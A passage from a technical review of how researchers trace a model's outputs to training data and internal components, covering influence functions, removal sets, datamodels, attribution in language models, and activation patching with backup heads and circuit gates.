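To test both methods, Wu, Flokas and colleagues planted systematic errors in training labels and measured how many Rain found. One model matched publications across two databases, and half of the matching pairs in its training data were mislabelled. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores about 1, the probability method scored 0.99 and the integer program 0.71. Ranking the records by how badly the model fitted them scored only 0.35, because the model had learned the errors. The task was harder with the Enron emails, where a rule had labelled every email containing the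 word "deal" as spam. The probability method scored 0.40 there, and the others scored lower.

A single complaint can replace a lot of manual checking. When some images of the digit 1 had the label 7, one complaint about the number of 1s produced a nearly perfect ranking, while correcting over 200 predictions individually produced a ranking that scored 0.87. The number given in the complaint didn't have to be right, but the complaint had to be correct about whether the count was too high or too low.

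These scores measure whether Rain finds planted errors, not how closely its estimates match the effect of retraining. Retraining after every ten deletions lets Rain correct its ranking. Wu, Flokas and colleagues describe Rain as fast enough for interactive use. A method that computed a separate influence function for every record took 46 seconds per round on the publications and two days on the emails.

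### Conditions behind a classifier's unfairness

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, combine conditions with retraining. Their system, Gopher, looks for groups of training records that make a classifier unfair. One measure of unfairness, or bias, is the difference between two groups of people in the probability of a favourable prediction. Gopher scores a condition as follows:

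```
bias reduction = (bias before − bias after retraining) / bias before
score          = bias reduction / share of training records deleted
```

Pradhan and colleagues call the first quantity "causal responsibility", but it does not involve contingency sets. Dividing by the share of records deleted prevents the trivial solution of deleting every record, since a classifier with no training data would guess at random and be perfectly fair.

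Gopher starts with conditions on one feature and combines them. It drops any condition that covers less than a chosen share of the data, here 5%. It keeps a combination only if deleting the records that match it reduces bias more than deleting either of the broader groups it came from. This rule would reject every combination for a monotone outcome, because deleting fewer records could never have a larger effect. The rule can work for a classifier because some records in the broader group may be reducing the bias.

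The table shows the highest-ranked condition for each of three datasets. Gopher ranks conditions by estimated effects because retraining during the search would take too long, but the bias reductions in the table come from actual retraining.

| Dataset | Model | Records deleted | Bias reduction | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, 1,000 people | logistic regression | 5% | 55.2% | 18 s |
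| US incomes, 48,000 people | neural network | 7.9% | 12.0% | 56 s |
| New York police stops, 72,548 people | logistic regression | 16.9% | 25.6% | 91 s |

In the German data, the classifier favoured older people, and the top condition was "female, aged 45 or over". Most people in this group had the label "low credit risk".

Pradhan and colleagues used the German data to compare the estimates with the results of retraining. The best estimates accounted for interactions between the deleted records and were close to the true effects when the model's parameters changed little. Adding up a separate estimate for each record was less accurate, especially for large groups. For deletions of up to 10% of the data, computing the estimates was up to four orders of magnitude faster than retraining.

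For the neural network trained on US incomes, however, the estimates were far too low, even though it had only one layer of ten neurons. This may have affected the ranking. A known flaw in the dataset is that it gives household income for married people, most of whom are men. Deleting all the married people, about 47% of the data, removed almost all the bias, but this condition was not among the top results. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this to a low score. But the true effect would give it a score of about 100/47 = 2.1, higher than the top condition's 12.0/7.9 = 1.5. More likely, Gopher underestimated the effect of deleting such a large group.

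### Conditions on training documents

The same approach could work for a language model if the outcome is an aggregate, such as the share of its stories that feature a lighthouse. Other abilities, such as arithmetic, could serve as Scorpion's normal points. An investigator could require that deleting a group of documents leaves these abilities unchanged, so that a group doesn't score well just because deleting it makes the model worse at everything.

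Documents have fewer reliable attributes than sensor readings. Source is the easiest to use, since the web address is recorded for most of OLMo's pretraining documents. The date of a web page may be when it was collected rather than when it was written. Many pages don't name an author. Someone would also have to assign topics, probably with another model, whose mistakes would put documents in the wrong group.

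The best-recorded attribute may not be the most useful one. If dozens of websites state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, deleting any one of them will probably change nothing, just as deleting everything about Tim Burton does not remove O. A condition on topic would delete all the articles about Curie, wherever they appeared, along with everything else they contain. Deleting an author's work should also delete copies, translations and summaries of it. Roy and Suciu solve this problem with foreign keys, but a training corpus usually has no table that links a work to the texts derived from it.

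Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouses to 3,053 stories, which form a group of this kind, selected by typical words. They are only 3.9% of the stories in OLMo 3's later training data, so Gopher's 5% threshold would have discarded them. A search for narrow habits would need a much lower threshold. Using estimates for single documents to find such groups is risky, because TRAK missed most of the right documents in Yu and colleagues' experiments when many of them stated the same fact.

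Testing groups also requires far fewer training runs than testing every document separately. With 20 sources, an investigator needs one full run and 20 runs that each leave out one source, before repeats to allow for chance. Testing the lighthouse stories would take even less computation. They belong to a later training stage, so an investigator could start from a copy of the model saved before that stage and repeat only the rest. But if two sources can substitute for each other, the investigator also has to delete them together, and 20 sources form 190 pairs.

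### When the condition only accompanies the cause

A condition can score well because its records happen to include the ones that matter or share some other property that matters. In a second test on the sensor data, sensor 18 gave false readings because its battery was failing. At *c* = 1, Wu and Madden's system returned "sensor 18, light between 283 and 354". The readings were highest at those light levels, but the light did not cause the fault.

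Deleting a group of records may end an outcome even if some of those records are unnecessary. For example, if deleting records A, B and C ends the outcome, but deleting only A and B also ends it, then C is unnecessary. Halpern and Pearl's definition excludes causes with superfluous parts, but a group described by a condition includes every record that matches, needed or not. Dividing a group's score by its size discourages including unnecessary records but does not prevent it.

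Crossing two conditions can help to separate their effects. In the small sensor table, sensor 3 has one reading at normal voltage, and deleting it changes the 11 am average by only 0.17 degrees, so the sensor's identity alone is not enough to explain the high averages. The table has no low-voltage readings from other sensors, so it cannot be used to test whether low voltage alone is enough. Using more than one complaint can narrow the group in a similar way. In one test of Rain, the planted errors affected low-income men in their forties. Using complaints about both the average for men and the average for people in their forties located the errors much better than using one complaint alone.

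In the birth data, deleting the records of married mothers lowers the ratio of good to poor scores, but this doesn't mean marriage makes babies healthier, since married mothers may also differ in income or age. Roy and Suciu say that their explanations do not establish causes, and that for the conference papers "the only way to prove causality would be to repeat the history". Without Bell Labs, its researchers might have written the same papers elsewhere.

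A language model can be retrained without a chosen group of records. If the lighthouses disappear from the model's output after retraining without the 3,053 stories, but not after retraining without 3,053 other stories chosen at random, the group contains a cause of the habit. This result would not show whether the cause is the lighthouses in those stories or something else about the stories, such as their style or a common origin.

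Changing the records instead of deleting them can answer that question. Gopher can also search for a change to a group's features that reduces bias. For the women aged 45 or over in the German data, it changed both age and gender, which reduced bias by 42.0%, compared with 55.2% for deletion. Because both features changed, this doesn't show which one mattered. With the stories, an investigator could replace only the lighthouses with villages. If the retrained model then wrote about villages, the setting in those stories would be the cause. If it still wrote about lighthouses, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the stories or in other data.

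## Experiments that remove training data

Retraining a model without a chosen group of documents tests whether that group caused a behaviour, but a large corpus has far too many documents to test them all this way. Most methods therefore pick candidates using an estimate that takes less computation than retraining. The better experiments then retrain without those candidates to check the estimate.

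### What an influence function estimates

Influence functions are the usual way to estimate the effect of removing training data, and Rain and Gopher also use them. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to robust statistics, where they measure how sensitive a result is to individual data points.

Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over N examples. Each example has a weight of 1/N in that average, and deleting it reduces the weight to 0. An influence function calculates how fast the best parameters would move if the weight changed by a tiny amount, then assumes that they keep moving at this rate until the weight reaches 0. For any quantity *f* that depends on the parameters, such as the probability of an output, the estimate is:

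```
change in f when example i is deleted  ≈  (1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ
```

Here ∇Lᵢ lists how steeply the example's loss rises with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for *f*. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and measures the curvature of that loss. Where the curvature is high, deleting one example moves the parameters only a little, because the other examples hold them in place.

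An average is the simplest model to try this on. Its only parameter is the number *w* that it predicts for every example, and minimising half the squared error makes *w* the mean. The noon readings in the sensor table were 35, 35 and 100, so *w* is 56.7. H is 1, and ∇L for each reading is *w* minus the reading. The estimated effect of deleting the reading of 100 is (56.7 − 100)/3 = −14.4, but the average actually falls to 35, a change of −21.7. The estimate is too small because it ignores the extra weight each remaining reading has after the deletion. With 3,000 readings the error would be negligible.

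The standard derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is seldom true of neural networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) derives influence functions without this assumption, as the limit of a method that follows a small change through the steps of training. This gives some reason to use the formula on neural networks, but the formula still extrapolates from small changes.

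### The smallest set that flips a prediction

A single example seldom decides a prediction, because others usually back it up. The database definition handles backups by removing a contingency set first. For training data, the matching problem is to find the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, did this for logistic regression models that sort texts into two classes. Influence functions work comparatively well on such models. Their simpler method is greedy:

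1. Estimate how much deleting each training example would change the predicted probability for the text in question.
2. Sort the examples by this estimate.
3. Go down the list, adding up the estimates, until the total would carry the probability across the threshold (usually 0.5).

An iterative version then adjusts the parameters as if the set had been removed, re-estimates the influence of its members, and looks for a smaller set within it. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average. For film reviews, it reduced the average size of the set from 247 to 151, out of 6,920 training reviews.

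Yang and colleagues then retrained each model without the set. These are the results of the iterative version when the model's features were word counts, as shares of all test texts:

| Texts | Set found | Prediction flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 78% | 78% |
| student essays | 12% | 11% |
| emotions | 91% | 91% |
| hate speech | 67% | 60% |
| tweets | 99% | 91% |

The sets were less reliable when the features came from BERT, an early neural language model. For tweets, the iterative version found a set in 90% of cases but flipped only 68% of the predictions. The greedy method's larger sets flipped 73%, so the iterative version had made some sets too small.

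The low figure for essays is probably due more to the estimation method than to the essays themselves. The task was to predict whether an essay earned an A, and 90% of the training essays did not. A classifier trained without those essays would see only As and would presumably predict an A for every essay. A removal set should therefore exist for almost every prediction of a lower grade. The search misses such sets because it adds up estimates meant for small changes, which understates the effect of a very large deletion.

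A removal set also gives a lower bound on responsibility. If removing a set of *k* examples flips a prediction, and removing any smaller part of the set does not, then for each example in the set, the other *k* − 1 form a contingency set, just as with database rows. Each example therefore has a responsibility of at least 1/*k*, and more if it has a smaller contingency set. This bound holds even though training is not monotone.

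The sets that Yang and colleagues found may include unnecessary examples, since neither method checks for them. An investigator can test whether one member of a set of *k* examples is necessary by putting it back and retraining the model once. If the original prediction returns, that member's responsibility is at least 1/*k*, even if other members are unnecessary.

In one case, where *k* was 1, the model had classed a favourable film review as negative, apparently because it described a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. Deleting one hostile training review, of a film about sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy, corrected the prediction, so that review has responsibility 1. The two reviews share little beyond a few words, which is a good argument for overturning the prediction. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could contest automated decisions in this way, for instance when a student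 disputes a grade. One difficulty they identify is that removing any of several different sets may flip the same prediction. In the three-item example, removing either {A, B} or {A, C} ends the outcome, so someone who disputes it could object to B or to C with equal justification.

### Datamodels

Influence functions predict the effect of removals from a single trained model. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead learned to predict it from examples of actual retraining. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, they proceeded as follows:

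1. Choose a random half of the training images and train a network on it.
2. Record the network's margin on each test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one.
3. Repeat this 300,000 times.
4. For each test image, fit a linear formula that predicts the margin by adding up a weight for every training image that was present.

Each network took 17 seconds to train on one processor, which adds up to about 59 days for all of them. The formulas' predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual average margin. For deletions chosen to have a large effect, the correlation between the predicted and true changes was 0.96.

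A datamodel avoids the main failure of the leave-one-out test. If we include each of A, B and C with probability 1/2 and fit a linear formula to O, the weights are 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. These are the Banzhaf values, which datamodels only approximate because their subsets have a fixed size and the fitting favours weights of zero. None is zero, because a random subset often lacks the items that could replace a given one. But a linear formula cannot express that, without A, B and C produce O only together. It predicts 1/4 for B alone and 1/2 for B and C together, when the true values are 0 and 1.

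Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate a prediction's data support, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the test image on average. For each test image, they removed the 10 training images with the largest datamodel weights, then 20, 40 and so on, and trained a few networks each time to find where the average margin fell to zero. They added 20% to the resulting size as a precaution. Among 300 test images, about half had an estimated support of 250 training images or fewer, and a fifth had fewer than 40. Retraining confirmed that removing the estimated set was enough to cause misclassification for over 90% of the 300. The best alternative way of choosing images needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the predictions.

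Flipping a prediction takes fewer wrong labels than deletions, because a wrong label both removes evidence for one class and adds evidence for another. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the greedy method to relabelling in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, and report that changing under 2% of the labels is usually enough. Their method proposed a set of labels to change for every film review, but only 72% of the predictions flipped when the model was retrained with word counts as features. For essays, it proposed a set in 77% of cases and flipped 40%.

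Another test used loan data in which 90% of the creditworthy applicants with a made-up "tag X" had been deliberately mislabelled as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with that tag, an average of 60% of the proposed relabelling set came from these mislabelled records, compared with 23% for other misclassified applicants. Relabelling can therefore help locate bad data. In database terms, however, relabelling deletes one row and inserts another, so the size of a relabelling set does not bound responsibility as defined for deletions.

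### Why greedy choice fails

Greedy methods assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that this assumption can lead to the wrong group even in linear regression, and even when the effect of deleting each example on its own is known exactly. They identify two ways in which the sum can differ from the group's actual effect.

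Amplification means that a group has a larger effect than its members' effects added together. In the sensor table, deleting one reading of 35 raises the noon average by 10.8, but deleting both raises it by 43.3, four times as much. Hu and colleagues give a formula for *c* identical examples:

```
effect of deleting all c copies        c · (1 − h)
───────────────────────────────   =   ─────────────
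 effect of deleting one copy            1 − c · h
```

Here *h* is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the model's prediction for that example depends on the example itself. For an average of three readings, *h* is 1/3, and with *c* = 2 the formula gives 4.

Suppose an analyst may delete two examples from a larger regression. In one pair of duplicates, each copy has leverage 0.1, and deleting either one changes the prediction by 2. In another pair, each copy has leverage 0.4, and deleting either one changes the prediction by 1. The greedy method deletes the first pair, which changes the prediction by 4.5 in total, although deleting the second pair would have changed it by 6.

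Cancellation is the opposite problem, in which deleting two examples has less effect than deleting one of them. Each deletion alone moves the prediction in the desired direction, but once the first example is gone, deleting the second moves it back. This cannot happen with a monotone query.

An adaptive greedy method deletes the most influential example, refits the model, and recalculates all the effects before choosing the next. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in their cancellation case, provided that the pair includes the most influential single example. The method does not solve amplification, because its first choice may be wrong. On real data, it beat the ordinary greedy method at every group size they tried, for linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. But neither method could start on the three-item example, where deleting any one item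 has no effect.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum directly. Let δ be the estimated shift in the parameters when the whole group is deleted, and let H_f be the curvature of the quantity *f*:

```
change in f  ≈  sum of the individual influences  +  ½ · δ · H_f · δ
```

δ is a sum over the group, so the new term contains a product for every pair of examples. A pair's product is large and positive when the two examples shift the parameters in ways that affect *f* similarly.

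Heo and colleagues compared estimates with the results of retraining for groups of similar examples, on which the plain sum does badly. They used six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. Their estimate ranked the groups more accurately than the alternatives in all six, and its rank correlation with the true effects was up to 0.67 higher than that of the plain sum.

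The correction works only if *f* is curved. In the regressions that Hu and colleagues analysed, *f* is linear in the parameters, so H_f and the new term are both zero. For the two sensor readings of 35, the corrected estimate is still 2 × 7.2 = 14.4, a third of the true effect.

Heo and colleagues also applied their method to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they fine-tuned the model on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, chosen by their method. The average score was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for choosing by the plain sum. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing by the plain sum gives many that teach the same thing. This experiment added data to the language model, and the comparisons with removal used only the smaller models.

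### Estimates and retraining in language models

For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so every method has to approximate it. EK-FAC approximates H one layer at a time. TRAK first compresses the gradients with random projections. Grad-Dot leaves H out and compares the gradients of the training document and the output.

Yu and colleagues tested all three on a public collection of facts by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining, and measuring how far the model's accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means that the method found documents the model needed. They also tried two changes to the methods. These are the results for the largest removal, averaged over eight retraining seeds:

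| Method | Fall in accuracy, standard version | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Grad-Dot | 7% | 23% |

Yu and colleagues' first change was to replace the standard loss, which scales each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that *p* is 0.99, the words that state the fact count for only a hundredth of what they would without this factor. The new loss omits the factor. In one example, the change moved a document that stated the right fact from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first.

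The second change, which could not be applied to TRAK, was to score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them. On the invented facts, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On the public collection, the second change made little difference.

Another common test is the linear datamodeling score. As *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes it for GPT-2, the test uses 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the training data. For each half, the tester adds up the attribution scores of its examples and uses the total to predict the model's loss on a test passage. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

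Hu and colleagues object that this test adds up individual scores, so a method may do well because it also assumes additivity. Random halves also rarely test for backups. If ten documents state a fact, a random half omits all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so 100 halves will probably never show what happens without the fact. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), which compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models, objects to correlations over whole rankings because someone selecting data only needs to know which of two examples has more influence.

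Retraining tests are rarer for open-ended text, where the facts may come from one document and the style from another. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes a check that trains models from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked examples. The check covers only four generated texts because each one requires new training runs.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

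Text matching, as in OLMoTrace, finds documents that share words with an output, but these are often not the documents that affect it most. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of document in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They searched all 365 million passages in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts.

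The researchers' methods included BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, and TrackStar, their own influence method. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. They call this a tail-patch.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
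|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, while those TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90 points.

Many influential passages could help the model guess the answer without stating the fact. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For lesser-known people, some passages matched only a first name, which the model could use to guess a nationality. Others repeated the answer many times in an unrelated context, such as a web page full of notices that an entry was available only in English. TrackStar selected more passages that stated the fact as models grew larger and trained for longer, so part of the gap may come from weaker models guessing more.

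The tail-patch test trains a finished model on one more passage. If the model already knows the fact in that passage, the extra copy will change little, even if earlier copies taught the model that fact. The leave-one-out test has the same weakness. The tail-patch also favours TrackStar to some extent, because TrackStar compares gradients at the end of training, and a single further training step follows such a gradient. Chang and colleagues chose the test because retraining a model of this size was not feasible. Their results are good evidence that stating a fact and moving the model towards it are different properties of a passage, but weaker evidence about which passages the model would have needed to learn the fact.

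### Credit among training stages

Developers usually train a language model in stages, such as pretraining on general text followed by fine-tuning. If only one stage could have produced a behaviour, investigators don't need to search the other stages' documents. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model and one trained without that stage's updates. This effect reflects more than the stage's data, because updates also depend on settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

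The method estimates the effect without retraining. For each update in the stage, it takes the exact change in the parameters, then calculates how every later update would have enlarged or shrunk that change. The stage's score is the sum of these results.

They compared the scores with actual retraining for models trained in three stages. The table gives the correlation across test examples:

| Task | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
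|---|---|---|---|
| hair colour in photographs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| toxic comments (a fine-tuned Gemma-3 language model) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues also prove an error bound that can grow exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The guarantee is therefore weakest for pretraining, which comes first and usually changes the model most. The X-ray results do not follow this pattern, but the bound describes only the worst case.

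In another test, they divided the fine-tuning on comments into ten stages and looked for the stages that taught the model to associate toxicity with mentions of race, gender or religion. Retraining without the three highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and retraining without the two stages with negative scores strengthened it.

This is a leave-one-out test with stages as the items, so if two stages teach the same habit, both may score close to zero. But there are few stages, and three have only eight combinations, so the developer of a small model could train on all of them. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, so the most direct test would be to repeat the training without that reward.

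### When the result depends on the seed

The starting parameters and the order of the examples depend on a random number called the seed, so a record can seem to be a cause in one training run but not in another. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from influence functions and TRAK change when the data are shuffled. In one comparison, an example received a high score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. The paper therefore redefines influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for the randomness of training.

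The effect of removing a record is then the change in the outcome's probability across training runs. Suppose that A, B and C are training documents, and that a run learns the content of each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The model can produce the answer if it has learned A, or both B and C. With all three documents, the probability of the answer is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.981. Without A it is 0.81, and without B or C it is 0.9. Leave-one-out now gives A an effect of 0.171 and B and C an effect of 0.081 each. These effects are above zero because a run sometimes fails to learn the remaining documents that could supply the answer.

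Responsibility can also be averaged over runs, just as blame averages it over the situations an agent thinks possible:

| What the run learned | Probability | Responsibility of A | Responsibility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.729 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, but not both B and C | 0.171 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C, but not A | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |
| not enough for the answer | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |

The expected responsibility is 0.54 for A and 0.45 for both B and C. A now ranks above the other two, which it did not do when every run learned everything. The leave-one-out effects are much smaller because they exclude the runs in the first row, where each document has a backup.

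A real training run does not produce a list of what the model learned, so an investigator would have to estimate these values by retraining. Matching runs by seed is not reliable, because deleting one document can change the order of all those after it. The investigator can still compare the share of runs that produce the outcome with and without a document. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% requires nearly 400 runs with the document and as many without it. Datamodels avoid part of this problem by averaging the margin over several runs. The outcome is then yes or no again, depending on whether the average falls below zero.

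An average can also hide an effect because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, removing a training example can change the distribution of results without changing the mean. Suppose every model trained without a certain document puts a lighthouse in half of its stories. When the document is included, half of the models put a lighthouse in every story and the rest never do. The average is 50% either way, but the document has a large effect on each model.

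## Experiments that switch off components

To find which parts of a trained model produce an answer, researchers change the activity of a component, such as an attention head or a neuron, while the model runs. Retraining shows what a model learned from its data but does not identify these parts. Testing a component takes only a few runs of the model, and because the parameters stay fixed, the result does not depend on the randomness of retraining.

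The standard method is activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with subject–verb agreement. A model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". To test whether a component affects this choice, an investigator does the following:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and record the component's activity.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how much higher "is" scores than "are". The usual scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities.
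3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace the component's activity with the value from step 1. Later components compute their activity as usual from the changed input.
4. Take the change in the score difference between steps 2 and 3 as the component's effect.

The choice of the second prompt also determines what counts as background. Many components, such as those that detect that a verb should come next, probably do the same thing for both prompts. Swapping identical activity changes nothing, so the test can only detect components that respond to the difference between singular and plural. In a database, an analyst makes a similar choice by declaring some rows endogenous and the rest exogenous.

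### Noising and denoising

Patching works in two directions. Noising puts activity from the altered prompt into a run that gives the right answer, as in the steps above. Denoising puts activity from the original prompt into a run on the altered one, to see whether the original answer returns. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

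Noising and denoising correspond to the two kinds of database explanation. Noising starts with the answer present and takes things away, like Why-So causality, while denoising starts without the answer and adds things, like Why-No causality. Suppose A, B and C are attention heads, and the model writes "is" (outcome O) if A carries the right signal, or if B and C both do.

| Head patched | Noising: the other two intact | Denoising: the other two corrupted |
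|---|---|---|
| A | O still holds | O returns |
| B | O still holds | O does not return |
| C | O still holds | O does not return |

Noising one head at a time finds nothing, because no head has a Why-So responsibility of 1. Denoising one head at a time finds only A, the one head with a Why-No responsibility of 1. B and C each have a Why-So and a Why-No responsibility of 1/2, so both methods miss them.

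Measuring a score instead of a yes-or-no answer can reveal causes that the answer alone would miss. In the one-neuron network described earlier, O holds if A + *h* is at least 1, where *h* = max(0, B + C − 1). With all three active, the sum is 2, and noising any one of them lowers it to 1. An investigator who records the sum therefore sees an effect from each, even though O still holds. Mueller thinks the effects of several causes in a network will often add up in this way, making each cause discoverable.

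The effects also disappear if a later component levels off. In one of Mueller's examples, either of two neurons can raise a third almost to its maximum, so removing one of them barely lowers the third. Researchers commonly include a component in a circuit only if its effect passes a threshold, so they treat a small effect as none.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Two findings show that language models have backup components. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy "Mary" to the output, and when the researchers ablated them, backup heads did the copying instead. In the same year, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which ablating important heads makes other heads contribute more.

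Ablating one head in a network can change what another does, because later components compute their activity from the outputs of earlier ones. Deleting a row from a database does not alter the other rows, so a database cannot repair itself in this way.

Suppose a main head adds 3 points to the score difference. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is active, but adds 2 points if someone ablates the main head. The model gives the right answer if the two heads together add at least 1 point.

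| Intervention | Points from the two heads | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | yes |
| ablate the main head | 2 | yes |
| ablate the backup head | 3 | yes |
| ablate both | 0 | no |
| ablate the main head, hold the backup at its normal activity | 0 | no |

Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption and writes that simple ablation would find the main head but not the backup. But the main head is harder to find the more the backup compensates for its loss. Here the main head's effect appears to be 1 point instead of 3, and with a perfect backup it would appear to be zero.

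The database definition would assign both heads a responsibility of 1/2, because ablating either one makes the answer depend on the other. But the backup head contributed nothing to the original answer. Freezing the backup at its actual value, as in the last row of the table, avoids this mistake because the answer then depends only on the main head. Halpern's 2015 definition allows this.

Backup heads become active only when something else fails, whereas A is active at the same time as B and C. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had shown such simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A study of Llama-2 7B that Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss comes close to showing it. As the model reasoned step by step, several pathways produced the answer in parallel, each using a different part of the text, such as the question or the worked examples.

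Not every behaviour has a backup that researchers can find. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They measured a circuit by denoising:

```
faithfulness = (score after patching − score on altered prompt)
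               / (score on original prompt − score on altered prompt)
```

One study found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in each of four models. Corrupting only the 20 highest-ranked connections in the full model reduced faithfulness to below 0.1, while no other set of 20 connections tested reduced it below 0.58. When the whole circuit was removed, the best replacement found in the rest of the network had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When only the top 20 connections were removed, the best replacement reached between 0.016 and 0.056, depending on the model.

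This is good evidence against a compact backup, but the search might have missed one for two reasons. First, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first layer's multilayer perceptron. If every route starts with that connection, removing it also disables any backups, just as deleting a row that belongs to every minimal support removes an answer. Second, the removed connections carried activity from the altered prompt, which favours the wrong kind of noun, so a backup would have had to outweigh that signal. Punzo and colleagues add that a backup could be spread over a much larger set of connections, or appear only with different data.

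### When dependence does not carry through

Mueller also warns that the dependence found by single interventions is not always transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, the hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

This cannot happen if every step is all-or-nothing and monotone. If removing X switches off Y, and switching off Y ends the outcome, then removing X also ends the outcome, because none of the removal's other effects can bring the outcome back. The hiker's case is different because removing the boulder also removes the danger.

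Neural networks are neither all-or-nothing nor monotone. Each neuron receives input from many others, so a single input seldom determines its value, and a signal can travel along many paths. Mueller therefore expects that dependence in networks will usually not be transitive. An exception is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, such as the complete activity at the end of a layer, but a unit that large is hard to interpret.

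A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can miss the components that feed an important one. Mueller demonstrates this with Pythia 70M, a small model that correctly continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. An earlier study had split the activity of the model's layers into features, patterns that each respond to a recognisable property of the text. One feature in layer 3 promoted the next item in a sequence, but the published circuit had no connections leading into it, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognises a sequence.

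Mueller repeated the search, but measured effects on that feature instead of on the output. The new circuit contained a chain of features:

- layer 0: particular numbers
- layer 1: sequences of numbers in any order
- layer 2: increasing sequences of numbers

A second chain led from commas in general to commas in lists of numbers. The circuit also included features for numbers in citations, which may just reflect the many citations in the sample. Database lineage can similarly include rows that are not actual causes.

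### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways in which components combine. In their simplest example, two attention heads feed a third component. If *x* is the sum of what the heads send, the third component's output is one of these:

```
AND:    max(0, x − 1)
OR:     1 − max(0, 1 − x)
ADDER:  x
```

In the AND and OR gates, each head sends 1 normally and 0 when ablated. The AND gate outputs 1 only if both heads are active, and the OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. In an ADDER gate, each head contributes its own amount.

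| Gate | Noising one head at a time finds | Denoising one head at a time finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both | neither |
| OR | neither | both |
| ADDER | both | both |

Estimating effects from gradients has the same weakness as single noising, because the OR formula is flat at *x* = 2. Greedy noising does slightly better. Corrupting the first head of an OR pair changes nothing, so the method leaves it corrupted, and the other head then becomes necessary. Greedy noising therefore keeps one head of each pair, but which one depends on the search order.

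For monotone outcomes, greedy noising ends with a minimal support. Greedy denoising starts with every component corrupted and restores each one unless that brings the answer back. The components left corrupted form a minimal removal set. In the three-item example, greedy noising returns {A} or {B, C}, and greedy denoising returns {A, B} or {A, C}.

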